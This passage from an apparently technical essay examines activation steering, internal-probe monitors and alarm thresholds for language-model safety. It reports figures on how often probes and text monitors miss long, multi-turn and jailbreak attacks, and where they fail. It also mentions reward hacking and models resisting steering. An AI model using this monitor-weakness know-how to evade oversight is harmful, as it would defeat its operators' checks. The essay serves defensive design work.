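Random pushes of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of the wrong answers, so the direction mattered. This is the best evidence in this group that steering can restore a specific right answer. But the models kept only 64% to 97% of the answers that were already right, because the probe was sometimes wrong.

The task also makes correction unusually easy. The probe chooses from the same short list as the model, so a system could print the probe's word and skip the steering. Ravulapalli and colleagues present the steering mainly as a causal test. In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied models at different stages of training. They compared a decoder that used the final internal state with one that used only the model's scores for the candidate answers, and detected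 no advantage for the internal state on the errors of late-stage models.

A reminder in the prompt can replace the push. Ravulapalli and colleagues inserted the probe's answer into the text before the question, which raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models. However, the most accurate model fell from 94.1% to 88.8%.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, tried to avoid such damage with a method called MERA. They train a linear probe to predict the size of the model's error, w·h, and choose a limit t. If the prediction is at or below t, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise they add the smallest vector that brings the prediction down to t:

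v = ((t − w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w

With w = (0.3, 0.4), h = (1, 1) and t = 0.5, the predicted error is 0.7. The formula gives v = (−0.24, −0.32), which lowers the prediction to 0.5. A larger predicted error produces a larger v.

To choose t, they try ten values on labelled examples and accept one only if the gain in accuracy exceeds a statistical margin,

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

where K is the number of values tried, δ the accepted risk of a false conclusion and N the number of examples. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the gain has to exceed 6.2 percentage points. Certifying a gain of one point would take about 38,000 examples. If no value passes, MERA doesn't steer at all. Hedström and colleagues call this abstention, but the model's original answer still goes out, right or wrong, so a monitored service would need a fallback for those cases.

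On models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the method closed up to 87% of the gap to perfect accuracy in spam detection and up to 53% on yes/no questions. On two question sets from the MMLU exam benchmark, it made no difference in 19 of 24 combinations of model, question set and scoring method. The method's caution is useful, but mostly for identifying tasks where steering doesn't help.

### Steering towards a safer kind of answer

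Steering works more reliably when it only has to change the kind of answer a model gives. Liu used refusal as a control, and the same code that had failed to correct exam answers made the model refuse more often.

Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "I don't know" on 4,000 questions about obscure facts. They asked each question again several times and called an error uncertain if the model rarely repeated it, and confident if it nearly always did. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by 2 to 5 points on confident ones. Few errors turned into right answers. Even when the model had answered correctly on another attempt, steering corrected 3% to 11% of errors, while random pushes corrected 6% to 9%.

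Refusing and saying "I don't know" are fallbacks, so steering a model to produce them is a way of tripping and is consistent even with the strong form of the thesis. Steering is a less reliable final element than ordinary code that deletes the flagged text and prints a fixed refusal. Such code would stop confident and uncertain errors equally well.

A different approach from 2026 limits activations to a normal range. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies it to models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, gives the formulas. For a direction v of length 1, let p = v·h be the activation's position along it, and let t be the limit:

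cap: h ← h − max(0, p − t)·v

floor: h ← h + max(0, t − p)·v

With a cap of 3, an activation of 5 drops to 3, and an activation of 2 doesn't change. MERA applies the same cap along the direction of predicted error.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a floor of this kind, which they call activation capping, to Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their direction runs from the model's average activation when it plays other characters to its average activation when it acts as its usual assistant. The floor stops the model from drifting too far towards the other characters. On 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a character to elicit harmful answers, the floor reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

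The capped models often still gave useful answers. In one simulated conversation, Llama without the floor encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With the floor, it recognized the distress and suggested that the user contact other people. This correction is worth having, but a rule against all in-place correction would forbid it.

But the 60% may be optimistic, because it comes from the best of many settings that Lu and colleagues compared on the same tests. Even at that rate, the floor leaves about 40% of the harmful answers in place, which in process safety terms is a risk reduction factor of about 2.5. Like a plant's ordinary controller, the floor acts all the time and needs a separate trip behind it.

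### What the successful corrections had in common

The experiments differ in whether the right answer was available, whether the steering direction was separate from the computation the task needs, and whether the chosen site controlled the output:

| Experiment | Right answer available? | Direction separate from the task? | Site controlled the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, trivia | Doubtful for many questions | Not measured | Not tested |
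| Basu and colleagues, triage | Yes, the probe detected the hazard | Not measured | Partly, with strong pushes |
| Liu, exam questions | Yes, in other attempts | Mostly not | Yes, many answers changed |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues, word pairs | Yes, in the prompt | Not measured | From 18% to 100% of errors |
| Liu, refusal | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

Availability alone is not enough, because the push also has to select the right answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues aimed each push at a particular word. Liu's fixed directions were meant to make answers less wrong in general, but one question may need option B and the next option D. The steered model drifted towards a single option, which made up 33% to 52% of its answers. If an answer to a yes/no question is wrong, the other answer is right, which may partly explain why MERA did much better on such questions than on exams.

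Liu measures separateness with a *specificity ratio*. Liu takes the directions for several kinds of error, finds the component they share, and calculates how much of each direction lies outside it. A ratio near 0 means the direction is almost the same as the general difference between right and wrong answers. The ratio was 0.999 for refusal and at most 0.21 for overthinking.

Removing the overthinking direction from the activations corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct answers wrong, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. This supports the idea of an overlap. Liu's explanation is that the model needs the same direction to reason about the question, so any change along it also disturbs good reasoning.

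The ratio is a weaker test of whether steering will work. Liu compares only two cases, and almost any random direction would also score near 1, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The refusal direction is about as far from the shared direction as a random one would be. So a high ratio is no evidence that steering will help, though a low one may be a reason not to steer.

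The control in the last column of the word-pair results is more informative. In it, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered towards the true answer instead of the probe's guess. This repaired every error on Qwen2.5-14B, so the failures that remained when steering with the probe's guess came from the probe. On DeepSeek-Coder it repaired only 18%, so even a perfect probe would have left more than four fifths of the errors. An operator with labelled examples can run this control before trying to improve the probe.

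### Corrections minus damage

A count of repaired errors says little until it is set against the damage to answers that were already right. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, r the share of wrong answers that the intervention repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

net = e·r − (1 − e)·d

The intervention helps only if e is greater than d / (r + d).

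On the word-pair task, Qwen2.5-14B's published rates correspond to 356 right answers and 44 wrong ones out of 400 test questions. Steering corrected 23 of the 44 wrong answers (52%) and spoiled 20 of the 356 right ones (5.6%). The net gain of three answers could easily be chance. At these rates, steering breaks even when the model's error rate is 9.7%, just below its actual 11%.

On an easier version of the task, the same model was wrong only 2.1% of the time. If r and d stayed the same, steering would repair 1.1% of all answers and spoil 5.5%, and accuracy would fall from 97.9% to about 93.5%. The actual loss might be smaller, since the probe should also make fewer mistakes on an easier task, but an intervention that repairs half of all errors can still make an accurate model worse.

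The triage study doesn't provide enough data for this test, because Basu and colleagues don't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. Hazards made up 6% of the real patient messages, so 1,000 messages would contain 60. At the study's overall rates, the model would catch 27 of them and miss 33. The best steering method would correct about 8 of those misses but cause the model to miss about 2 hazards it had caught. If steering also caused false alarms on 1% of the 940 harmless messages, it would add about 9 errors, more than the net gain of 6. A missed emergency does far more harm than a false alarm, so the service might still accept the extra errors. To decide, its operator would have to measure how often steering causes false alarms and choose how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

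In the imaginary service with 100 harmful requests among a million, steering every request would be hopeless. Even if it repaired every harmful reply, it would have to spoil fewer than about one good reply in 10,000 to repair more replies than it spoiled. The operator would therefore steer only the requests that the probe flags, and e becomes the share of flagged requests that are really harmful.

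Sadeghi and Becker tried this kind of gating while steering models towards "I don't know". In Llama, steering every question made the model withhold an extra 7% of the answers it had previously got right. Steering only the flagged questions reduced this to 2% and kept about two thirds of the benefit on uncertain errors. In Gemma, the share of correct answers withheld was already below 1%, and gating barely reduced it.

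A steering method that passes the net test still doesn't check individual answers. In the word-pair experiment, the probe chooses the target, so a successful push makes the model agree with the probe, and that agreement isn't evidence that the answer is right. None of these steering methods has a counterpart to the mixing plant's simulator for open-ended answers, so they don't refute even the strong form.

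### What remains unknown about larger models

The failed corrections were all in models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in the word-pair repairs had 14 billion. Lu and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion, but they stress that none was a frontier model, and they switched off reasoning in the one model that offered it. These results don't show how often steering would correct an error in the strongest models of late 2026.

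Some results suggest that better models might be easier to correct. In their first experiments, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that when a model gave the wrong word, the probe was more likely to recover the right one if the model was generally good at the task. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that the benefit of steering grew from almost nothing during training in Pythia models of two sizes.

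In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models ordinary how-to questions while steering their activations towards unrelated topics. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering was still active. It did this successfully in 3.8% of its responses, while the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised Llama's rate to 14.8%.

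McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same behavior could undo helpful steering. They can't tell whether the behavior comes from the model's size, its architecture or its training. The effect is small for now, but it would matter much more if it grew as models became more capable.

The net test also becomes harder to pass as models improve, even if their errors stay just as easy to repair. With an error rate of 20%, an intervention that repairs half of the errors can spoil up to 12.5% of the right answers before it does net harm. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.5%.

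Outside researchers can rarely measure these rates on the strongest models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such methods need access to weights and activations, which developers of proprietary models seldom give. The paper also cites a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than steering. A developer that wants to correct errors inside its model should therefore compare steering with a better prompt, a retrained model and no correction.

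## How an internal probe raises an alarm

A pressure transmitter measures one quantity, but a probe starts from thousands of numbers for every token in a text that may be a million tokens long. It has to reduce them to one score that the system can compare with a threshold. The faults the alarm catches depend on the examples the designers train the probe on, the layer they read and how they combine the tokens.

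### Training the probe

Training a probe starts with labelled texts. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 harmless prompts, and 41 conversations that turned malicious over several turns. The language model processes each text once, and the designers store the activations from a chosen layer.

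Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, training probes on part of the data and comparing layers on the rest. The best depth varies by model, and in the seven that Roy and colleagues tested, it ranged from the input layer to 85% of the way through.

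The training procedure converts the probe's score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and measures the error with the *cross-entropy loss*:

L = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

The label ℓ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The example in the first section had a score of 0.6, which gives p = 0.646. If the text is harmful, the loss is 0.44. If it is harmless, the loss is 1.04. Each training step then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

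w ← w − η(p − ℓ)h  and  b ← b − η(p − ℓ)

where η sets the step size. Suppose the text was harmless and η is 0.1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights change from (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) to (0.67, 0.36, −0.43), b drops from −0.5 to −0.56, and the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Kramár and colleagues repeated a refined version of this step 1,000 times over the whole training set.

A probe can lower its training loss by using any pattern that separates the labels, even one unrelated to harm. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write their training examples and found that its first attempts relied too much on particular words. They changed how they generated examples, then used a classifier that only counts words to find and remove examples whose labels could still be predicted from such words.

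### From token scores to one score

A linear probe can score every token separately. Call the score of token j s_j. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. An *exponential moving average* instead updates a running value at each token,

E_j = 0.5·s_j + 0.5·E_(j−1)

and uses the highest value it reaches. An *attention probe* learns a second list of weights, q, that decides how much each token counts:

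score = Σ exp(q·h_j)·s_j / Σ exp(q·h_j)

A *maximum of rolling means* averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

Suppose a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores +4 on each token, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A harmless text also contains one stray token that scores +6. The attention probe gives the harmful tokens and the stray one about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rules differ:

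| Rule | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 100,000 tokens | Harmless text of 1,000 tokens with one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 0.45 | −0.98 | −0.86 |
| Highest moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest single token | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.3 |

The mean misses the passage in both texts because 980 harmless tokens outweigh 20 harmful ones. Attention makes the passage count for as much as 400 ordinary tokens, which is enough in the shorter text but not in the longer one. The highest single token and the moving average catch the passage in a text of any length, but the stray token also triggers them. Only the ten-token mean gets all three cases right, but it would miss a fault that shows in a single token and can't add up weak evidence scattered across a long conversation.

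Kramár and colleagues designed a probe called *MultiMax* for long texts. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a shorter vector y_j. Several "heads", each with its own weights v_k, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

score = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

The heads can pick tokens in different places, and adding harmless text never lowers the score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines this idea with the other rules. It has ten heads, takes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest average. They also ran AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found designs that use maxima of this kind.

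A probe that uses the maximum token score is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long text, because every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 1% of the time. A prompt of 900,000 tokens would almost always cause one.

### Long prompts and other shifts

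Kramár and colleagues tested this on prompts filled with software code, close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the attacks, a harmful request stood before the code, after it or just before the last batch of code. Other tests used conversations that turned malicious gradually, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. The thresholds came from short prompts only. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same texts as a text monitor:

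| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
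| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The pattern matches the invented example. The mean and attention probes caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. The moving average caught the long attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. That figure is rough because the published percentages imply only 61 such conversations. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

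Training on long prompts also solved the attention probe's problem, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations of million-token texts don't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe did about as well after training on short examples alone. With either approach, more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks still got through, and attackers who tailor their prompts to the monitor succeed even more often.

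These results cover only cyberattacks, and only prompts rather than the model's replies. The ranking of the best designs is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best version. They estimate that if they repeated this, the selected probe would beat AlphaEvolve's best design only about half the time. This random variation is far too small to explain the mean's failure on long prompts.

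Changing the subject matter can degrade a probe's performance similarly, even if the texts stay short. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.630 for a standard probe moved from one set of mathematics problems, MATH, to an easier one, GSM8K, on the same language model. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.753, which is still far from reliable.

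By contrast, small numerical differences between training and deployment seem harmless. A live service processes requests in batches of varying size, often at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, so the same prompt produces slightly different activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports tests of 768 probes under such changes, in which the noise made no practical difference for probes that read a fixed prompt.

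A few labelled examples from the live service can help a probe a lot when the subject matter changes. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test setting. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best text monitor that used only a prompt. A design basis for a probe should therefore state the lengths, conversation types and subjects it covers, and the operator should collect labelled examples of each.

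### Compared with text monitors

The main alternative to a probe is a *text monitor*, a separate language model that judges the visible prompt and response. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four probes with two text monitors on responses that Qwen 2.5 32B had written to jailbreak prompts. One text monitor was a general 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained for the task, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a specialized monitor with 4 billion parameters.

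They first scored complete responses, then repeated the test while each response was still unfolding, scoring it again every 32 characters:

| Monitor | AUROC on complete responses | Harmful responses caught while unfolding | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses flagged while unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
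| Rolling-mean probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Trained 7B text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

Both text monitors beat every probe on complete responses, but this ranking is a poor guide to performance on partial ones. The trained 7B monitor was almost perfect on complete responses, yet it caught the fewest harmful ones while they were being generated. Among the probes, the mean probe did best on complete responses, but the rolling-mean probe raised alarms earlier and flagged fewer safe responses.

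The rolling-mean probe and Qwen3Guard performed similarly. The probe caught 316 of 346 harmful responses and flagged 3 of 172 safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 328 and flagged 10. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds using only 28 safe responses, so a different sample could have changed how the two compare.

The difference in extra computation is much larger. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much as the rolling-mean probe. For each token, the probe takes a vector that the monitored model has already computed, multiplies each of its 5,120 entries by a weight, and adds the results. This takes about 10,000 operations, while a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

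That ratio makes the computation added by a text monitor look larger than it is. The monitored model needs about 64 billion operations per token, so Qwen3Guard adds roughly an eighth to the total. An operator may well accept that for a better detector, or run the text monitor only on cases a probe has flagged. The probe also loses its advantage if the operator has to run the text through a second model just to obtain activations.

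Other comparisons had similar results. In the Gemini study, the selected probe had an overall error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with wide uncertainty on both. This rate weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. When McKenzie and colleagues set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%. Neither monitor would be good enough to block users' messages by itself.

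### Compared with the model's own confidence

For factual errors, an even simpler alternative is to use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Roy and colleagues multiplied these probabilities, adjusted the product for the answer's length, and used the result as a measure of confidence. On their 500 trivia questions, this measure detected wrong answers better than the best probe in five of the seven models. The largest gaps were in the two largest models, Pythia-6.9B (0.761 against 0.660) and Qwen 2.5 7B (0.752 against 0.671). The probe was better in the two smallest models, by 0.032 and 0.008.

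These figures come from the table of results, which shows a gap of 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's abstract gives 0.157. With either figure, a probe for factual errors needs an advantage other than accuracy, and Roy and colleagues argue that this advantage is time.

### When the alarm comes

An alarm raised before the first token can stop a bad response before any of it is written. The system can refuse the request, send it elsewhere or look up the facts first. But as the first section showed, errors the model has yet to make are much harder to detect at this point than hazards in the message. Waiting for Qwen 2.5 7B to complete its answer and using confidence instead of the probe would raise the AUROC for detecting wrong trivia answers from 0.63 to 0.75.

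Roy and colleagues also suggest that in larger models the probe's signal is strongest at this early point, but the evidence is thin. They compared the signal before the first token with the signal four tokens later in seven models, and two of the differences had p-values below 0.05 (0.012 and 0.038). They write that one of these remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, but that correction requires the smallest of seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and the smallest here is 0.012. They also report no test of whether a probe outperforms the model's probability for its first token, which is available at the same moment.

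During generation, an alarm can stop the rest of the response. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens and harmful instructions begin at token 50. At the median alarm positions in the comparison by Guan and colleagues, Qwen3Guard would raise its alarm at about token 17 and the rolling-mean probe at about token 72. By the time the probe raised its alarm, the user would already have about 22 tokens of the instructions. Checking each token's score before releasing it wouldn't prevent this, because the earlier tokens passed their checks, so the service would have to hold back a stretch of text. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token buffer would delay the reply by two seconds.

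Guan and colleagues measured how far into a response the alarm came, but not whether it came before the harmful part. The very early alarms may also be easier to achieve in this test than in ordinary use, because all the prompts were jailbreaks and the first few words of a reply may already show whether the model is refusing or complying.

The monitor has the most evidence at the end of a response, but by then it can prevent harm only if the service has held back the entire text. Holding back a 500-token reply at the same speed would make the user wait ten seconds before seeing anything. If the user has already received the text, the alarm can only start a follow-up, such as a correction or a review of the account. Agents are easier to protect in this respect because the monitor can read a whole command before it runs.

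The software must also allow an alarm to stop the system. Khatri's library offers probes that can abort a request and asynchronous probes that only observe, receiving activations through a queue of limited size. An asynchronous probe slows the service less and can alert an operator or help with later investigation, but it can't stop the system before the text goes out.

### What the probe is reading

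A plant's automatic shutdown works without a diagnosis because the high pressure that triggers it is also what bursts the vessel. A probe may respond to something that only tends to accompany harm, in which case it works only as long as the two occur together.

McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult prompts by hand and found simple cases where their probe failed. It flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". It also erred in the opposite direction, giving a request for instructions on harassing people in the street a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. A high AUROC doesn't rule out such shortcuts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.998 that doesn't necessarily mean the detector identified malicious content.

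A probe can also detect a real signal other than the fault the operator cares about. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a value one too high or ten times too large. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

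In all five cases, a probe distinguished contexts containing a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe predicted whether the error would spoil the final answer no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Measures based on the models' token probabilities were worse than the probe at detecting the planted error, and none reached an AUROC of 0.70.

An operator who withheld every flagged answer would therefore withhold answers the error had made wrong at about the same rate as answers it hadn't. The alarm is still useful because it shows that something in the context is wrong, so the right response is to check the earlier steps.

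The chance-level result shows that the probe couldn't tell which planted errors mattered, but it is weaker evidence about whether probes can predict wrong answers in general. Under Goel and colleagues' formula, an error counts as spoiling an answer only if the model solved the same problem without it. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points. Spoiled answers were therefore rare, and most of the answers they were compared with were wrong anyway.

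Goel and colleagues also ran two tests, which any designer could copy, to check whether the probe relied on shortcuts. First they kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the probe couldn't benefit from having seen a near-copy. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003. Then they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 every time. The probe had evidently learned something more general than the features of one kind of error. But neither test could have shown that the probe didn't predict failure, because that required labels for the final outcome.

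When the model redid the corrupted step after an alarm, the probe fired on 32% to 39% of the cases instead of nearly all of them, but accuracy didn't improve. As with steering, the answer can still be wrong after the probe stops firing. Another method drew several candidate steps and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, using roughly ten times the usual computation, but four answers are too few to establish a success rate.

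A further test is whether the activations add anything to the visible text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers in the long mathematical reasoning of two Qwen3 models. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probes' advantage was real but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe uses information in the activations.

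They also sorted the wrong answers by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and checking how often it still succeeded. In some cases, the model could have reached the right answer up to a particular step, but almost never after it. With the cutoff at 50%, the probe missed 81% of these cases on the larger model, compared with 47% of the cases in which success had remained possible throughout. The overall AUROC does not show this difference, so a design basis that treats "wrong answers" as a single fault would overstate what the probe can detect.

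Finding the decisive step was harder still. No single probe located it more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning and always guessed a late step. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. A system would need to locate the step to repair the reasoning by going back to just before the mistake, but it can withhold the answer without knowing where the mistake occurred.

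## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

A system that withholds flagged answers also withholds some good ones. In the running example, 100 of each day's million requests are harmful. Suppose the service's probe has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

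Statisticians call this share *precision*. If b is the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

The same probe looks very different at other base rates:

| Base rate | Right alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (running case) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
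| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 6% (real patient messages in the triage study) | 54,000 | 9,400 | 85% |
| 36% (all cases in the triage study) | 324,000 | 6,400 | 98% |

An operator who tested this probe on a mix of cases like the triage study's would find that almost none of its alarms were false, but after launch almost all of them would be false.

Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the probe's precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 8.3%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to drop to 0.009%.

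An alarm with low precision can still be useful. Here, an alarm raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112. Whether that justifies a trip depends on how much harm the trip prevents and how much of a burden it imposes.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, given its score. Let C_miss be the cost when a harmful reply reaches the user, C_false the cost of tripping on a harmless request, and r the share of the harm that the fallback prevents. Delivering the answer costs p·C_miss on average. Tripping costs p(1 − r)·C_miss + (1 − p)·C_false, because some harm still gets through. Tripping is therefore the cheaper choice when

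p·r·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_false

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = C_false / (C_false + r·C_miss)

Suppose a harmful reply does $1,000 of damage (all costs here are invented). If a weaker model answers instead, a false alarm costs the user about $0.50 in lost quality. The weaker model still gives attackers some help, so this fallback prevents only half of the harm, and its break-even probability is 0.5 / 500.5, or about 0.1%. Suspending the account until somebody has reviewed it prevents 95% of the harm but costs a legitimate user $50, so its break-even probability is 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

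Now suppose the operator can run the same probe at two settings. The loose one is the setting above, with 90 right alarms and 9,999 false ones a day. The strict one gives 50 right alarms and 100 false ones. The daily benefit, in harm prevented minus the cost of false alarms, is:

| Fallback | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model answers | +$40,000 | +$25,000 |
| Account suspended | −$414,000 | +$42,500 |

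An operator can't choose a threshold before choosing the response to an alarm. The loose setting is better if the response is to fall back to the weaker model, but if the response is suspension, it would do more damage than having no monitor at all.

This is because the loose setting adds alarms on 40 harmful requests and 9,899 harmless ones, so 0.4% of the added alarms are correct. That is above the 0.1% needed to justify rerouting but far below the 5% needed to justify suspension. A service could also use both fallbacks, rerouting at the lower threshold and suspending at the higher one, much as the pressure vessel had an alarm at 3.5 bar and a trip at 3.75 bar.

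A probe's output is not p, however. Designers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, as Guan and colleagues did with 10,000 of each. In the earlier training example, a score of 0.6 corresponded to a probability of 65%. If that probe had learned from a balanced set, the same score in the running case would mean a probability of about 1 in 5,500, because harmful requests are so much rarer there. The score at which to trip is

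s* = ln(p* / (1 − p*)) + ln((1 − b) / b)

This gives 2.3 for the weaker model and 6.3 for suspension. The formula is only a starting point, because the texts in each class often don't resemble those in training.

### The costs implied by Google's weights

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security requests.

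The weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses apply to rates, so they don't make a single false alarm worse than a single miss. In the running case, one percentage point of false alarms is 9,999 requests, while one percentage point of misses is one request. One miss therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, and the break-even probability is 0.1%, the same as for the cheap fallback above.

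Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. For the design they selected, the change had these effects:

| Error | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security requests | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
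| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

If the running service's traffic consisted of short prompts like these, the higher weight would catch about 8 more attacks a day and cause about 4,900 more false alarms. Only roughly 0.17% of the extra alarms would be for real attacks, so the change would be worthwhile if an alarm triggered a fallback that did little harm when the alarm was false, but not if it triggered suspension.

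At either weight, harmless security requests set off the probe about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag such requests occasionally. They set the threshold on validation data that contained no harmless security requests, so the weight of 2 affected only the final test score. An operator who wants to limit false alarms for security professionals has to include their requests in the validation data.

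### When a 1% target becomes 3.9%

Even a well-chosen target may not hold on new data. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds meant to flag 1% or 5% of safe responses, then measured how many safe responses each monitor flagged in the test set:

| Monitor | Flagged at the 1% target | Flagged at the 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Last-token probe | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 6.8% | 12.2% |
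| Attention probe | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| Trained 7B text monitor | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.1% | 5.6% |

At the 5% target, the mean probe flagged about 92 of 483 safe responses instead of 24. The calibration and test responses came from the same pool, so the traffic hadn't changed, but only 51 of the calibration responses were safe. The lowest rates a threshold can produce on 51 responses are 0% and 2% (one response), so no setting matches a 1% target exactly.

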